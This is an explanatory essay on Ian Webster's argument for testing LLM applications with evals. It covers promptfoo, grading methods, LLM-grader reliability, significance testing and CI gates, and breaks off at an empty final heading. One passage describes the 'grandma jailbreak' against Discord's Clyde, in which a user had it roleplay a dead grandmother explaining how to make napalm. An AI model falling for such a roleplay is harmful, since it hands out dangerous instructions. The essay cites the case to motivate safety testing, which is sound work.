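# Ian Webster's Case for Systematic Testing of LLM Applications

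## Webster's argument against judging prompts by eye

Ian Webster, a software engineer, argues that developers should test applications built on large language models (LLMs) the way they test other software, with written cases that they rerun after every change. He made the argument in a May 2023 blog post, alongside promptfoo, an open-source tool for running such tests. He was arguing against the habit of changing the wording of a prompt, trying a few inputs and judging whether the replies look better.

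An LLM, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes in text called a prompt and produces text in reply. An LLM application is software that sends prompts to such a model and uses the replies. A bank's support chatbot, for example, puts the developers' standing instructions (the system prompt) before the customer's question. Many applications also have a retrieval pipeline, which finds relevant documents, such as the bank's fee schedule, and gives them to the model to answer from. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A developer can reword the system prompt in seconds but needs much longer to learn how the change affects answers to the thousands of questions customers may ask.

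Webster ran into the problem at Discord, a chat platform that began with gamers. In *Iterating on LLM apps at scale*, a conference talk, Webster (2024) recalled starting the company's developer platform team and later leading the teams that built its LLM products. One of these was Clyde, a chatbot that could use tools and look things up. Discord launched it to more than 200 million users, though that figure measures the size of the rollout rather than how many people talked to Clyde. In a16z's *Democratizing Generative AI Red Teams* (2024), a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Webster said he wrote Promptfoo for side projects and then took it to work because Clyde had the same problem. Promptfoo became a company in 2024 and announced in March 2026 that it would join OpenAI, according to AI Engineer's *Ian Webster*, a speaker profile.

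### Fixing one case and breaking another

Five weeks before Webster's post, the software engineer Mitchell Hashimoto named the habit of judging prompts by eye "blind prompting". Hashimoto (2023), in *Prompt Engineering vs. Blind Prompting*, defined it as "a crude trial-and-error approach paired with minimal or no testing", plus a very superficial knowledge of prompting. Webster (2023), in *An open-source framework for prompt engineering*, borrowed the term and added a reason why the habit fails. He compared tuning a complex prompt to playing whack-a-mole, because a change that fixes one use case breaks an unrelated edge case. Programmers call such a break a regression, and a developer who rereads only the case just fixed will not see it.

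Webster gave no data for this in 2023. Commey (2026) later ran a relevant experiment, reported in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models did three tasks with 30 test cases each: extracting data from text into JSON (a strict format that other programs can read), answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following formatting instructions. Ordinary code graded every reply. When Commey appended a set of generic rules to the prompts, Qwen went from passing 4 extraction cases to passing 22, but on the document questions it fell from 26 to 9. A developer who checked only extraction would have shipped the change without noticing that drop.

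Llama reacted differently to the same rules. Its score on the document questions rose from 19 to 22 and its extraction score hardly changed, so the side effects also depend on the model. The experiment was small: Commey wrote the tasks, prompts and checks, ran each case once, and used models far weaker than the best now available, so the sizes of these changes may well not carry over. The basic finding, that a sensible-sounding improvement can wreck an unrelated task, is harder to dismiss because Webster reported something similar from Discord. The team there was tempted to add a special case to the prompt for every failure its tests found. These additions helped less and less and then made results worse, and removing instructions made a big difference. Testing had not stopped fixes from causing new failures, and if anything it had led to more of them.

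People still judge prompts by eye mainly because it is quick. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners who build things like banking chatbots and call-centre summarisers. Their everyday method was the "gut-check", in which they edited the prompt, looked at a handful of outputs and judged how it felt. One team settled on its system prompt after three developers had tested it with roughly 100 queries in sessions of an hour or two. The practitioners wanted numbers, and produced them when they had to convince a client or a manager, but labelling outputs by hand took so long that one of them could arrange human review only about once a month. Five interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but these practitioners seem to agree with Webster about rigour and to doubt that they have time for it on every change. Webster doesn't dismiss the quick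 look entirely. He said on the a16z podcast that Clyde also started on "vibes", and that a vibe check was great for getting to about 50%.

### Putting a number on "better"

The first step in Webster's remedy is to quantify improvements. In his example, a new prompt raises precision from 85% to 93% and recall from 76% to 87%. These figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

Precision and recall suit tasks in which the application has to pick out certain items. If it flags abusive messages, precision is the share of flagged messages that are abusive, and recall is the share of all abusive messages that it flags. In a test set with 100 abusive messages, Webster's old prompt would catch 76 and wrongly flag about 13 harmless ones, while the new prompt would catch 87 and wrongly flag about 7. The choice is easy here because the new prompt improves both measures. Often a prompt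 that flags more messages gains recall but loses precision, and the developer has to decide which kind of mistake is worse.

To get such numbers Webster proposed five steps:

1. Define test cases, meaning inputs that represent the situations the application will meet.
2. Form a hypothesis about what would improve the prompt, and set up the prompt versions and models to compare.
3. Run every combination and record the outputs, along with speed and cost.
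4. Create a grading rubric, and mark each output pass or fail or give it a score.
5. Analyse the results side by side and select the prompt with the highest total score.

Developers now call a repeatable run of this kind an eval. The number of outputs to grade grows quickly. For example, testing three prompt versions on two models with 50 inputs produces 300 outputs.

Engineers can follow the list and still judge outputs by eye. In the simplest case, Webster wrote, the engineer looks at each output and marks it pass or fail. Code, another model or hired raters have to take over the marking only when there are many cases and frequent changes. Unlike in blind prompting, every version of the prompt gets the same inputs, and someone records the verdicts.

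The fifth step can miss the regressions that the procedure is meant to catch, because a total can rise while results on one task get worse. Commey compared five prompt versions, including one with careful general guidance, worded so as not to conflict with any task's required format. If a single application had to do all three of Commey's tasks, this version would get 69 passes out of 90 on Qwen, compared with 50 for the original prompt, and 69 on Llama, compared with 39. Both are the best totals of the five, so a developer following Webster's rule would choose this version for both models. But it does worse than the original on the document questions, with 21 passes instead of 26 on Qwen and 16 instead of 19 on Llama. That loss may be acceptable, depending on what the application is for, but the developer has to check the results for each task to notice it.

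### How test-driven the procedure is

Webster called this "normal stuff for iterating on a complex system" and thought that only its use on prompts was still uncommon. The closest equivalent in ordinary programming is the unit test, a short piece of code that checks one small part of a program, such as whether a sales-tax function returns the right amount for a price of 100. Many teams use a continuous integration (CI) system to run all their tests automatically whenever someone changes the code, so that they catch regressions early. Webster hoped that teams would run prompt evals in the same way.

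Commey gives reasons to think the comparison is less close than it looks. The same prompt can produce slightly different replies on different runs, and two replies can mean the same thing in different words. Users' idea of a good answer is hard to write down, and the company that supplies the model may update it without saying so. Webster's 2023 advice deals with part of this. He told developers to prefer prompts so small and specific that only a limited range of outputs is likely, and to avoid subjective criteria where they can. This advice suits an application that extracts dates better than it suits a companion like Clyde.

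Promptfoo's early documentation made a larger promise: "test-driven prompt engineering, not trial-and-error". By September 2023 the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2023) was describing the tool with the same phrase. The phrase alludes to test-driven development (TDD), in which a programmer writes a failing test first and then the code that makes it pass. In the strict version that the programmer Kent Beck describes in *Canon TDD*, the programmer lists the scenarios, turns exactly one of them into a runnable test, changes the code until that test and all the earlier ones pass, optionally tidies the code, and returns to the list for the next one.

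Webster's procedure is looser than that. The test cases come first, but the rubric comes fourth, after the run, so the model can produce its outputs before anyone has written down what a good one would be. Beck warns against copying the values a program has computed into the test as the expected values, which defeats the double checking that gives TDD much of its worth. Someone who writes a rubric after reading 300 fluent replies can make a milder version of this mistake by describing whatever the model happened to do. Waiting has some merit, though. Lee and Kahng point to earlier research in which people's standards shifted as they worked with a model's outputs, so a rubric written before seeing any may be a poor one.

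In practice promptfoo encourages the stricter order, in which developers set the conditions before they see any output. In the worked examples of Webster's 2023 post, the developer writes the conditions in a configuration file next to the inputs before running anything (a pirate's story about tropical fruits, for instance, has to contain the word "banana"). Hashimoto had also started with the right answers. For a calendar application that has to find the date in entries like "CorpConf on 11/4", he paired sample entries with their correct outputs before drafting any candidate prompts.

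Amanda Askell, who works on the character of Anthropic's Claude models, said without qualification in December 2024 that tests come first: "You write down tests and find a system prompt that passes them." Her procedure starts with messages that the model handles wrongly by default. The developer finds a system prompt that corrects these responses, then looks for messages where the model misapplies the new instructions, fixes the prompt, adds to the test set and repeats. This is closer to Beck's method because the first tests all begin by failing, although Beck would take them one at a time. It also includes a search for problems caused by each fix, whereas Webster's five steps reveal such problems only if the developer happened to include the right case at the start.

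### Failures that happen once in a million times

By 2024 Webster had a second argument, based on scale. He told his audience that if something goes wrong one time in a million, it will happen 200 times at Discord. This is an expected count, not a report of 200 actual incidents. He reached it by multiplying 200 million users by one millionth, which treats each user as a single chance for failure, although one person might send Clyde hundreds of messages and another none.

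Webster's experience launching Clyde explains his concern. He said that security, legal and safety review repeatedly held up launches and was harder than working on the models or the product. Colleagues doing these reviews needed to know how likely Clyde was to, for instance, teach a child to build a bomb. A developer who has only tried some prompts and liked the replies can tell them little about that likelihood.

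Webster's calculation is good evidence that rare failures matter to a large service and that an afternoon of trying things out will probably miss them. A small test suite could also miss them. If the test cases were a random sample of what users type, a suite of 300 would have about a 0.03% chance of hitting a one-in-a-million failure. If all 300 passed, a standard statistical rule of thumb would let the developer be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below 3 in 300, or 1%, which would still allow up to two million failures over 200 million occasions. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million test cases, all passing.

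In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the same gap in testing the models themselves. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The researchers estimate the probability that the model misbehaves on each query, which is often tiny but not zero, instead of counting passes and failures. They then extrapolate from the ten worst queries to the worst one in a much larger batch. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten. The method assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones, and it requires much more measurement than a list of cases in a configuration file.

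The best defence of Webster's position is probably that test cases do not have to be a random sample. What became known as the grandma jailbreak worked on Clyde: a user asked it to play a dead grandmother who used to explain at bedtime how to make napalm. Very few users will ever type that, but once a developer knows about it, they can add it to the suite as a single test case and run every later version of the prompt against it. This does not help with failures that nobody has thought of. Hashimoto warned that even a prompt with 100% accuracy on its test set probably has unknown inputs that make it fail, and he advised developers to keep collecting failures from real use and adding them to the set.

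## Choosing what to test and how to grade it

In the Discord talk, Webster told developers to treat evals as unit tests and to write them so that most of them each test a single step of the application. A chatbot like Clyde would have an eval for moderation, one for each tool it can use, and perhaps "one big honking eval" that runs the whole application from end to end. The small evals should be fast and ideally deterministic, meaning that ordinary code does the grading and always gives the same output the same grade.

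Small evals make a failure easier to trace. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that replacing a lost card costs $10 when the fee is $15. It may have answered from memory instead of looking up the fee, found last year's fee schedule, or misread the current one. Each mistake needs a different fix, but an end-to-end test shows only that the answer was wrong.

### Testing an application that searches

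Webster's example was a chatbot that searches the web and summarises what it finds. He would write one suite to test whether the chatbot decides to search, and another that gives it the fixed text of a web page and tests the summary. The summary suite never uses a live database or search, so a change on the web can't cause a worse result.

Grading the decision to search takes no judgement, because the software can keep a log of the tools the model called. Among the checks in Promptfoo's *Deterministic metrics* is one that passes if the log contains the expected tool, and developers can reverse it for questions that need no search. Another handles requests that need several tools. It combines the precision and recall of the model's choice of tools into an F1 score:

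F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a user asks for the weather and a flight booking and the model calls only the weather tool, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. This score doesn't measure what inputs the model gave the tools. A chatbot that searched for credit card offers when the customer had lost a card would still get full marks for using the search tool, so promptfoo has another check that compares the search terms.

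Webster's two suites can both pass while customers get wrong answers, because neither tests what the search brings back. The chatbot may rightly decide to search, find last year's fee schedule and summarise it accurately. *Evaluating RAG pipelines*, a guide in Promptfoo's current documentation, shows how to test the retrieval step alone. A question about reimbursement, for instance, has to bring back the file `reimbursement.md` and the words "Employee Reimbursement Policy". Code can grade this, though the test will also fail if someone renames the file.

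Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics* describes looser checks, which use a language model to compare the question, the retrieved text (the "context") and the reply. Applied to the bank's chatbot, they work like this:

| Check | What it measures | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Context recall | Whether the retrieved text contains the facts that the right answer needs | The search finds a page about card designs, with no fees |
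| Context relevance | How much of the retrieved text bears on the question | The search finds 40 pages of fees, with one line on lost cards |
| Context faithfulness | Whether the retrieved text supports the reply | The page gives $15 and the reply gives $10 |
| Answer relevance | Whether the reply addresses the question | The reply explains how to block the card and gives no fee |

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines context recall as the number of claims in a reference answer that the retrieved text supports, divided by all the claims in that answer. If the reference answer makes four claims and the retrieved text supports three, recall is 0.75. Promptfoo scores all four checks from 0 to 1. Its default passing score of 0.5 is lenient for answers about a bank's fees, but developers can raise it.

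A reply can be faithful to its source and still be wrong, for example if it repeats last year's fee from last year's schedule. Context recall would expose the problem only if the reference answer contained the current fee.

The end-to-end eval is still necessary because small error rates add up. A chatbot might search when it should 95% of the time, find the right page 90% of the time and summarise it correctly 95% of the time. If these failures are independent, only about 81% of customers get a right answer, even though each part could seem to work well when tested separately.

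### Where test cases come from

In *An open-source framework for prompt engineering*, Webster expected growing companies to switch from assembling test cases by hand to collecting them from users. The application would ask users to give particularly good or bad replies a thumbs up or down, and developers would turn those replies into test cases.

Webster said that privacy and other constraints kept Discord from feeding live conversations back into its evals. Instead, the team collected test examples from employees' own use of Clyde and from posts on Twitter and Reddit, keeping successes as well as failures. It did run some simple evals on live replies and sent the results to Datadog, the monitoring service it already used for the rest of the product.

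Public posts are a skewed sample because people tend to share replies that are funny or alarming. A developer is more likely to find something like the grandma jailbreak on Reddit than a slightly wrong answer about notification settings. Thumb ratings probably have a milder version of the same bias, since a user has to care enough to press the button. They also come without a reason, so a developer has to read the conversation and work out which condition the reply should have met.

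### Four ways to grade an output

Webster's 2023 post ranks four ways to grade, and advises developers to use the earliest one that will do the job: code, semantic similarity, an LLM grader, and human raters. Promptfoo runs the automatic kinds from assertions, each of which is a single condition on an output. This configuration has one of each:

```yaml
prompts:
  - 'Use this page: {{page}} Answer this question: {{question}}'
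providers:
  - openai:gpt-6-sol
tests:
  - vars:
      page: 'Replacing a lost card costs $15 and takes five days.'
      question: 'I lost my card. How much is a new one?'
    assert:
      - type: contains
        value: '$15'
      - type: similar
        value: 'A replacement card costs $15.'
        threshold: 0.8
      - type: llm-rubric
        value: 'Is polite and does not blame the customer'
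```

The `contains` assertion is plain code, which Webster put first because it is cheap, quick and deterministic. It also matches text literally, so a check for "$15" passes "A new card costs $150" and fails "fifteen dollars". A developer can write a stricter pattern, but only after thinking of the case that needs it.

The `similar` assertion compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. According to Promptfoo's *Similarity (embeddings)*, the default score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is their dot product *a·b* divided by the product of their lengths. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1. Here, the reply passes if it scores 0.8 or above. Webster suggested this kind of grading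 for translations and summaries, where many wordings are equally good.

A similarity score is much worse at checking facts. In an example from the documentation of LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building retrieval pipelines, "The sky is yellow" scores 0.918 against the reference "The sky is blue" and passes. A reply with the wrong card fee could easily pass too. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evals, object to such generic scores in *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* In their example, an estate agent's assistant offers unavailable viewings or confuses one type of client with another, and a similarity score catches neither mistake. They do see a use for similarity in tuning search.

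The `llm-rubric` assertion sends the reply and a written criterion to a language model, which judges whether the reply meets the criterion. Webster thought developers might trust a model to check grammar or identify a topic, or at least to do a first pass, and could also try it on tone. Human raters come last, for qualities such as empathy that need several opinions or special training.

The ranking puts cost and repeatability ahead of accuracy. A careful human rater is probably the best of the four at judging whether a reply to a grieving customer shows compassion, and a search for the word "sorry" is surely the worst.

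### A lowercase letter as a test of tone

Discord wanted Clyde to sound casual. According to Webster, the team tested this by checking whether each reply began with a lowercase letter, instead of using an LLM grader or a specially trained classifier. He roughly estimated that this got them more than 80% of the way for 1% of the work, but he gave no measurement of how often the check agreed with people's sense of what was casual.

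The check passes a formal reply such as "per section 4 of the user agreement, your enquiry is now with the relevant department" and fails a casual one such as "I'd skip it tbh, the sequel's way better", because "I" is a capital. It also becomes less informative once developers use it to choose between prompts, because an instruction to start every reply in lowercase would get a perfect score and might change nothing else about the tone.

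Still, the check suited Clyde's actual problem. Webster recalled that in long conversations the weaker models, such as Llama and GPT-3.5, drifted away from the system prompt and back towards a generic ChatGPT personality, which users hated. A model that has drifted this way will usually start with a capital letter. The check was probably worth the effort for catching this one failure, though it is a poor definition of casual speech.

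### Criteria that shift as people grade

All these assertions require the developer to know what a good reply looks like. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners try to define this using EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark sample outputs good or bad, and picks the assertions that best match those marks. Most of the practitioners worked on a task the researchers supplied, in which a model had to pick up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describe each name in a sentence.

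Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After reading more outputs, they decided to accept those in which most of the items were proper nouns. The researchers used the term "criteria drift" for this process, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading.

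Deterministic checks have the same problem. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another would accept "Nike" without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked for "#" in the output. The code always returned the same result on the same text, but it tested the wrong thing for the participant who wanted Nike left out.

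Nine people working for up to 40 minutes can't show how much a real team's criteria would drift. Some of the drift may have come from participants getting to know an unfamiliar task, and someone who has run a bank's support desk for years would presumably start with firmer views. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the participants were adapting them to what the model did. Someone who moves from "all proper nouns" to "mostly proper nouns" may have discovered what they wanted all along, or may have started accepting the model's usual mistake, and it is hard to tell which from the grades.

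Shankar, the lead author of that study, and Husain give advice based on this finding in *Should I practice eval-driven development?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025). On whether developers should write evals before they build a feature, their answer is "Generally no." An LLM can fail in too many ways for anyone to predict, so they recommend reading real outputs first and writing evals for the errors that turn up. They make an exception for constraints that are clear in advance, such as never mentioning competitors.

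Husain still held this view in September 2026, after trying Anthropic's new eval-building tool on conversations from an apartment leasing assistant. The main complaint in *Claude's new auto eval tool* (Husain, 2026) is that Claude asked the testers to choose from a menu of possible failures before they had read any conversations. The eval it then built for call transfers combined four different errors into one verdict, although code could have checked three of them. Husain would have preferred one error per eval, which is close to Webster's advice to keep evals small. But the tool found real problems, and Husain rated it the best so far at finding them in one go.

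Webster can fairly reply that a serious failure should be tested for before it happens even once. Discord's safety reviewers, for example, could not reasonably wait until Clyde had taught a child to build a bomb. Husain and Shankar's exception seems to cover that case, and Webster's habit of collecting failures from internal trials and Reddit is close to what they recommend. The two sides differ more over qualities like tone and helpfulness, where the evidence favours reading a batch of outputs before settling the criteria.

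A developer who changes a criterion needs to regrade earlier outputs, which is easy to overlook. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers who adjust a marking scheme partway through a pile of essays and then have to re-mark the earlier ones. If a developer relaxes a criterion and grades only the new outputs with it, the score may rise even though the prompt is no better.

### How far to trust an LLM grader

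An LLM grader is a prompt sent to a model, so it can fail in the same ways as the application it grades. Several practitioners in the EvalGen study found LLM graders harder to trust than code, partly because they could read and correct the code.

The same paper reports a small test of whether the assertions EvalGen selects agree with human judgement. Two of the researchers graded every output from two applications by hand, and EvalGen used 16 of those grades per application to select assertions. On summaries of doctor-patient calls, the selected assertions caught about 9 of the 27 bad outputs. On product descriptions, they caught about 36 of 49 but also rejected 39% of the good ones. Both sets of assertions mixed code with LLM graders, and the models were those of 2024, so these figures are not error rates for LLM graders in general. They do show that a sensible-looking test suite can miss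 most of the outputs a person would reject.

At the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested LLM graders directly. They took material that experts had already scored: 235 school essays, 48 answers to biology questions, 596 replies to harmful requests, and transcripts of AI agents trying to order DNA. Five models graded it using several prompting methods, and the researchers measured how far each grade fell from the experts' score, as a share of the scale. The simplest method, a single prompt containing the experts' own rubric, worked best overall. With it, GPT-4.1 had these average errors:

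| Material | GPT-4.1 | Non-expert people |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 15.9% |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 18.7% |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8% | not tested |
| DNA-ordering transcripts | 3.8% | not tested |

On essays scored from 1 to 6, an error of 13.4% is about two-thirds of a point. The comparison with people is weak because only three non-experts graded each kind of material. After allowing for differences between individual graders, the researchers put the model's lead at 3 percentage points on the essays and 1.5 on the biology answers, and the biology result could be chance. The study's headline figure, a 9-to-25-point cut in error, compares the single-rubric method with other LLM graders, not people. The model has a clearer advantage in cost, since the researchers estimate that it was more than a thousand times cheaper than the non-experts.

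Developers should worry more about what happened when the researchers had a model rewrite the rubrics to be more detailed and structured. This made almost no difference to GPT-4.1's grading of the essays, but its average error on the same replies to harmful requests rose from 9.8% to 43.6%. Commey found that sensible-sounding additions could make an application's prompt much worse, and the same is evidently true of a grader's prompt.

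A developer can't assume that their own grader will match RAND's good results either. The rubrics that worked came from experts, whereas an `llm-rubric` assertion is often a single line. The models are now old, and newer ones may well grade better. Specialised subjects may be harder to grade. Dev and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Szymanski and colleagues in which LLM graders' scores correlated poorly with those of experts, and they advise people who build benchmarks to check their graders against experts before using them.

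Checking an application's automated grader means having someone who knows the subject mark a sample of outputs, then comparing the grader's verdicts with that person's separately for the good and bad outputs. If 95 of 100 outputs are good, a grader that passes everything agrees with the human 95% of the time but catches none of the failures.

Some grading errors also do more damage than others. A grader that is slightly too strict with every reply may still rank two prompts correctly, but one biased towards long replies will favour whichever prompt produces them. LLM graders can also be biased towards their own outputs. In Webster's 2023 example, GPT-4 graded replies from GPT-3.5, but today developers can set up self-grading by accident. Promptfoo warns that the model under test may grade its own outputs if a developer names it in one of the default settings and doesn't choose a grader.

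## Comparing prompts and models, and catching regressions

Once every output has a verdict, the developer can compare prompts and models. Promptfoo lays the results out as a grid, with a row for each test case and a column for each combination of prompt and model. Each cell shows the output, whether it passed, what the call cost and how long it took. With three models, two prompts and 100 test cases, the grid has six columns and 600 outputs.

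The rows are often more useful than the column totals for finding out what went wrong. If all six combinations fail the bank chatbot's question about a lost card, the assertion may be wrong, or the page they all received may lack the fee. If prompt B fails on all three models and prompt A passes, the fault is probably in prompt B.

A current example in Promptfoo's *Getting started* puts 15 riddles to three GPT-6 models, which takes 45 calls plus those for the LLM grader. It also fails any response that costs more than 15 cents or takes more than a minute. Promptfoo checks these limits only after a response finishes, so they don't cap the bill or cut off a slow call. Webster said the trade-off between cost and accuracy became difficult as usage grew at Discord. A column with 91 passes may well be a better choice than one with 93 if it costs a tenth as much.

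A grid can also become too large for promptfoo. In *About AI Evals*, a mid-2025 Hacker News discussion, a user called Onawa liked the tool but found that it "broke down" with too many independent variables. For example, combining 100 questions with five languages and four types of customer makes 2,000 test cases, or 12,000 outputs across six columns.

### Whether a difference is real

Suppose prompt A passes 85 of the 100 cases on one model and prompt B passes 93. Someone following Webster's 2023 procedure would pick B for its higher total. These numbers resemble the precision scores in his example, but the calculations below are not his. They treat the 100 cases as a sample of what customers might ask, since a different 100 would give somewhat different totals.

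The cruder calculation treats the two results as if they came from separate sets of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas. A pass rate *p* on *n* cases has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 3.6 points for A and 2.6 for B. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 4.4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference, from about −0.6 to 16.6 points. Because the interval includes zero, B could be no better than A, although it could also be much better.

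This ignores the fact that both prompts faced the same questions. Comparing them case by case might give this:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 83 | 2 |
| A fails | 10 | 5 |

The 88 cases on which the prompts agree don't help to choose between them. In the other 12, B fixed ten failures and broke two cases that had worked. If the prompts were equally good, each of these 12 cases would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, would occur about 4% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.04, by the exact McNemar test). *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard one for comparing two systems on the same items. The approximate version needs at least 25 disagreements, according to *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017), so the exact version is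 the one to use with only 12.

Miller's formula for paired results gives an interval of about 1.4 to 14.6 points, which is consistent with the test. The totals alone would not have shown whether the difference was significant. If B had fixed 13 cases and broken five, the scores would still be 85 and 93, but *p* would be about 0.10.

A *p* of 0.04 does not mean that B has a 96% chance of being better, and its calculation assumes that the developer had planned to compare these two columns. Six columns make 15 pairs, and the largest of 15 gaps will often be due to chance. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models on a knowledge test. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the 36 possible pairs.

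The test also assumes that the cases are independent. Two of Promptfoo's 15 riddles are almost the same. The answer to both is breath, described as light as a feather but impossible to hold for long, so a model that solves one will probably solve the other. Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

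Some of the 12 disagreements may be due to chance rather than the prompts, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces only prediction noise, which is usually the larger of the two. On a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable gap between two typical models is 11 points if the developer treats the results as separate samples. Pairing the results lowers it to 8 points, and pairing and averaging together lower it to between 2 and 4.

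Miller advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words) to get steadier results, because doing so changes the behaviour under test. On a true-or-false question, a model that is right 60% of the time at the normal setting would be right every time at zero. The score would be steadier, but it would no longer reflect the application that customers use.

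More careful comparison helps little with rare failures, because a system that passes all of 300 test cases could still fail just under 1% of the time.

### Prompts tuned to one model

In his 2024 talk, Webster called prompts "a form of vendor lock-in". Developers would take a prompt written for GPT, try it on Claude when a new version came out, and judge Claude by the result. He thought OpenAI had a "crushing advantage" because everyone was used to writing prompts in a style that suited its models. He told developers to spend time adapting a prompt before testing another company's model.

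Commey's experiment suggests that prompts don't always transfer well between models, since the same added rules helped Llama with the document questions and hurt Qwen. In the Hacker News discussion, a user called shrumm described a similar problem at the company Cleric, where new models rarely beat the current one on evals because the team had optimised its prompts for the current one. shrumm therefore took an only slightly lower score as a strong sign that a new model was actually better. That is a reasonable guess, but the team would have to adapt the prompt and rerun the eval to confirm it.

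Others in the thread had found switching easy. TeMPOraL said that for the previous two years moving to a newer model had been "an easy win" for anyone whose main problem was capability, so a much better model can evidently overcome the lock-in. The fairest way to compare models of similar quality is to put about the same amount of prompt work into each and then compare their best columns. Running the old prompt unchanged is still useful if the team has to switch right away and wants to know what will break.

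### Patching the prompt for every failure

Webster also warns against adding an exception to the prompt for each failure found in a grid. Discord made a habit of this, and it ended up making results worse.

This may partly be overfitting, or adjusting something so closely to known examples that it does worse on new ones. A prompt with 40 exceptions for 40 failed cases might pass all 40 and be no better for customers. Webster's own explanation was that the model needed room to do the most reasonable thing. If he is right, a long list of exceptions could hurt even the cases it was meant to fix. He gave no scores showing which of these happened at Discord.

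A developer can check whether a prompt is overfitting its test cases by holding some of them back. With 100 cases, the developer might use 70 while editing the prompt and run the other 30 only when a version seems ready. If the pass rate rises on the 70 but falls on the 30, that suggests overfitting, while a fall on both suggests that the instructions are interfering with each other. Thirty cases can reveal only a large drop, because at a pass rate of 90% the standard error is about 5.5 points. They also stop being unseen once the developer edits the prompt in response to them.

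The same problem can bias the McNemar test. If someone wrote prompt B after reading prompt A's 15 failures, the ten fixes partly reflect B being written for those cases, and the *p* of 0.04 is weak evidence that B would do better on new questions. The comparison needs cases that nobody used in writing either prompt.

Failed cases still belong in the test suite, but adding a line to the prompt for each one requires care. Removing or simplifying an instruction is worth trying first.

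### From the command line to every pull request

Webster described the slide on building an "eval culture" as the most important in his talk. He said evals should run on the developer's own machine, without a cloud service, and that running dozens a day should be easy, "a quick reflex in the command line". A developer should be able to run them on a plane, as long as the model is also on the laptop.

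A new test also needs to be tested. In *Automate the Testing of Your LLM Prompts*, Whalen used promptfoo to check that summaries of customer service calls mentioned whether the agent seemed professional. Whalen then deleted the instruction to mention this from the prompt, reran the eval and confirmed that the LLM grader failed the summary. If the summary had passed, the assertion would have been useless for catching that regression.

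Next, at Discord, "every PR got an eval". A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change that colleagues review before it goes in. In the most basic version, the developer pastes a link to the eval results into the PR so that reviewers can see them next to the new wording. Webster suggested that ambitious teams could later move the evals into continuous integration (CI).

Promptfoo's *Testing Prompts with GitHub Actions* describes how to automate this on GitHub. When a pull request changes a file in the prompts folder, promptfoo tests the old and new versions and posts a link to the comparison. The sample set-up watches only that folder, but a change to the retrieval pipeline can also cause a regression, so developers need to add the pipeline's files to the list of watched files.

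### When passing every test is too much to ask

CI can also block a change. The sample GitHub set-up in Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* does this if any test case fails, and Promptfoo's *Command line* lists the tool's default required pass rate as 100%. Requiring every test to pass is normal for unit tests, because ordinary code usually gives the same result every time.

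An LLM application often doesn't give the same result on every run, so a gate that requires every test case to pass can block harmless changes. Suppose that each of 100 independent cases passes 99% of the time. The chance that they all pass is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the gate would block about 63% of harmless changes. Developers would probably rerun the eval until it passed, which lets real faults through. A case that fails half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three tries.

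Promptfoo also documents a looser gate that requires a 95% pass rate. With the same 100 cases, it would almost never block a harmless change. But if a bad edit raised every case's failure rate from 1% to 4%, the gate would let the edit through about 79% of the time. The gate also counts all failures equally, whether the chatbot was impolite or explained how to make napalm.

The sample script for this gate has two problems. It leaves out cases that ended in an error, such as a timeout, so a run in which half the calls crashed could score 100%. The script also never runs if the pass rate is below 100% and the CI system stops at the first failed command, because the eval command reports failure below 100% by default. Setting promptfoo's own threshold to 95 avoids the second problem.

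In the Hacker News thread, the user xpe was uneasy about accepting a pass rate below 100%, because it blurs the line between a score and a unit test, and recommended tracking regressions test by test. A team can accept a lower pass rate and still track regressions by keeping a short list of cases that must always pass, preferably with deterministic checks, and comparing results on the rest with the previous version's. Some tools, such as llmci, run an eval over several rounds and use statistical significance to decide whether to block a change. On its own, a significance test is too lenient for a small suite. A change that breaks five cases and fixes none gets a *p* of 0.06 on the exact McNemar test, so it would not be blocked at the usual 0.05 threshold.

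### How much identical runs differ

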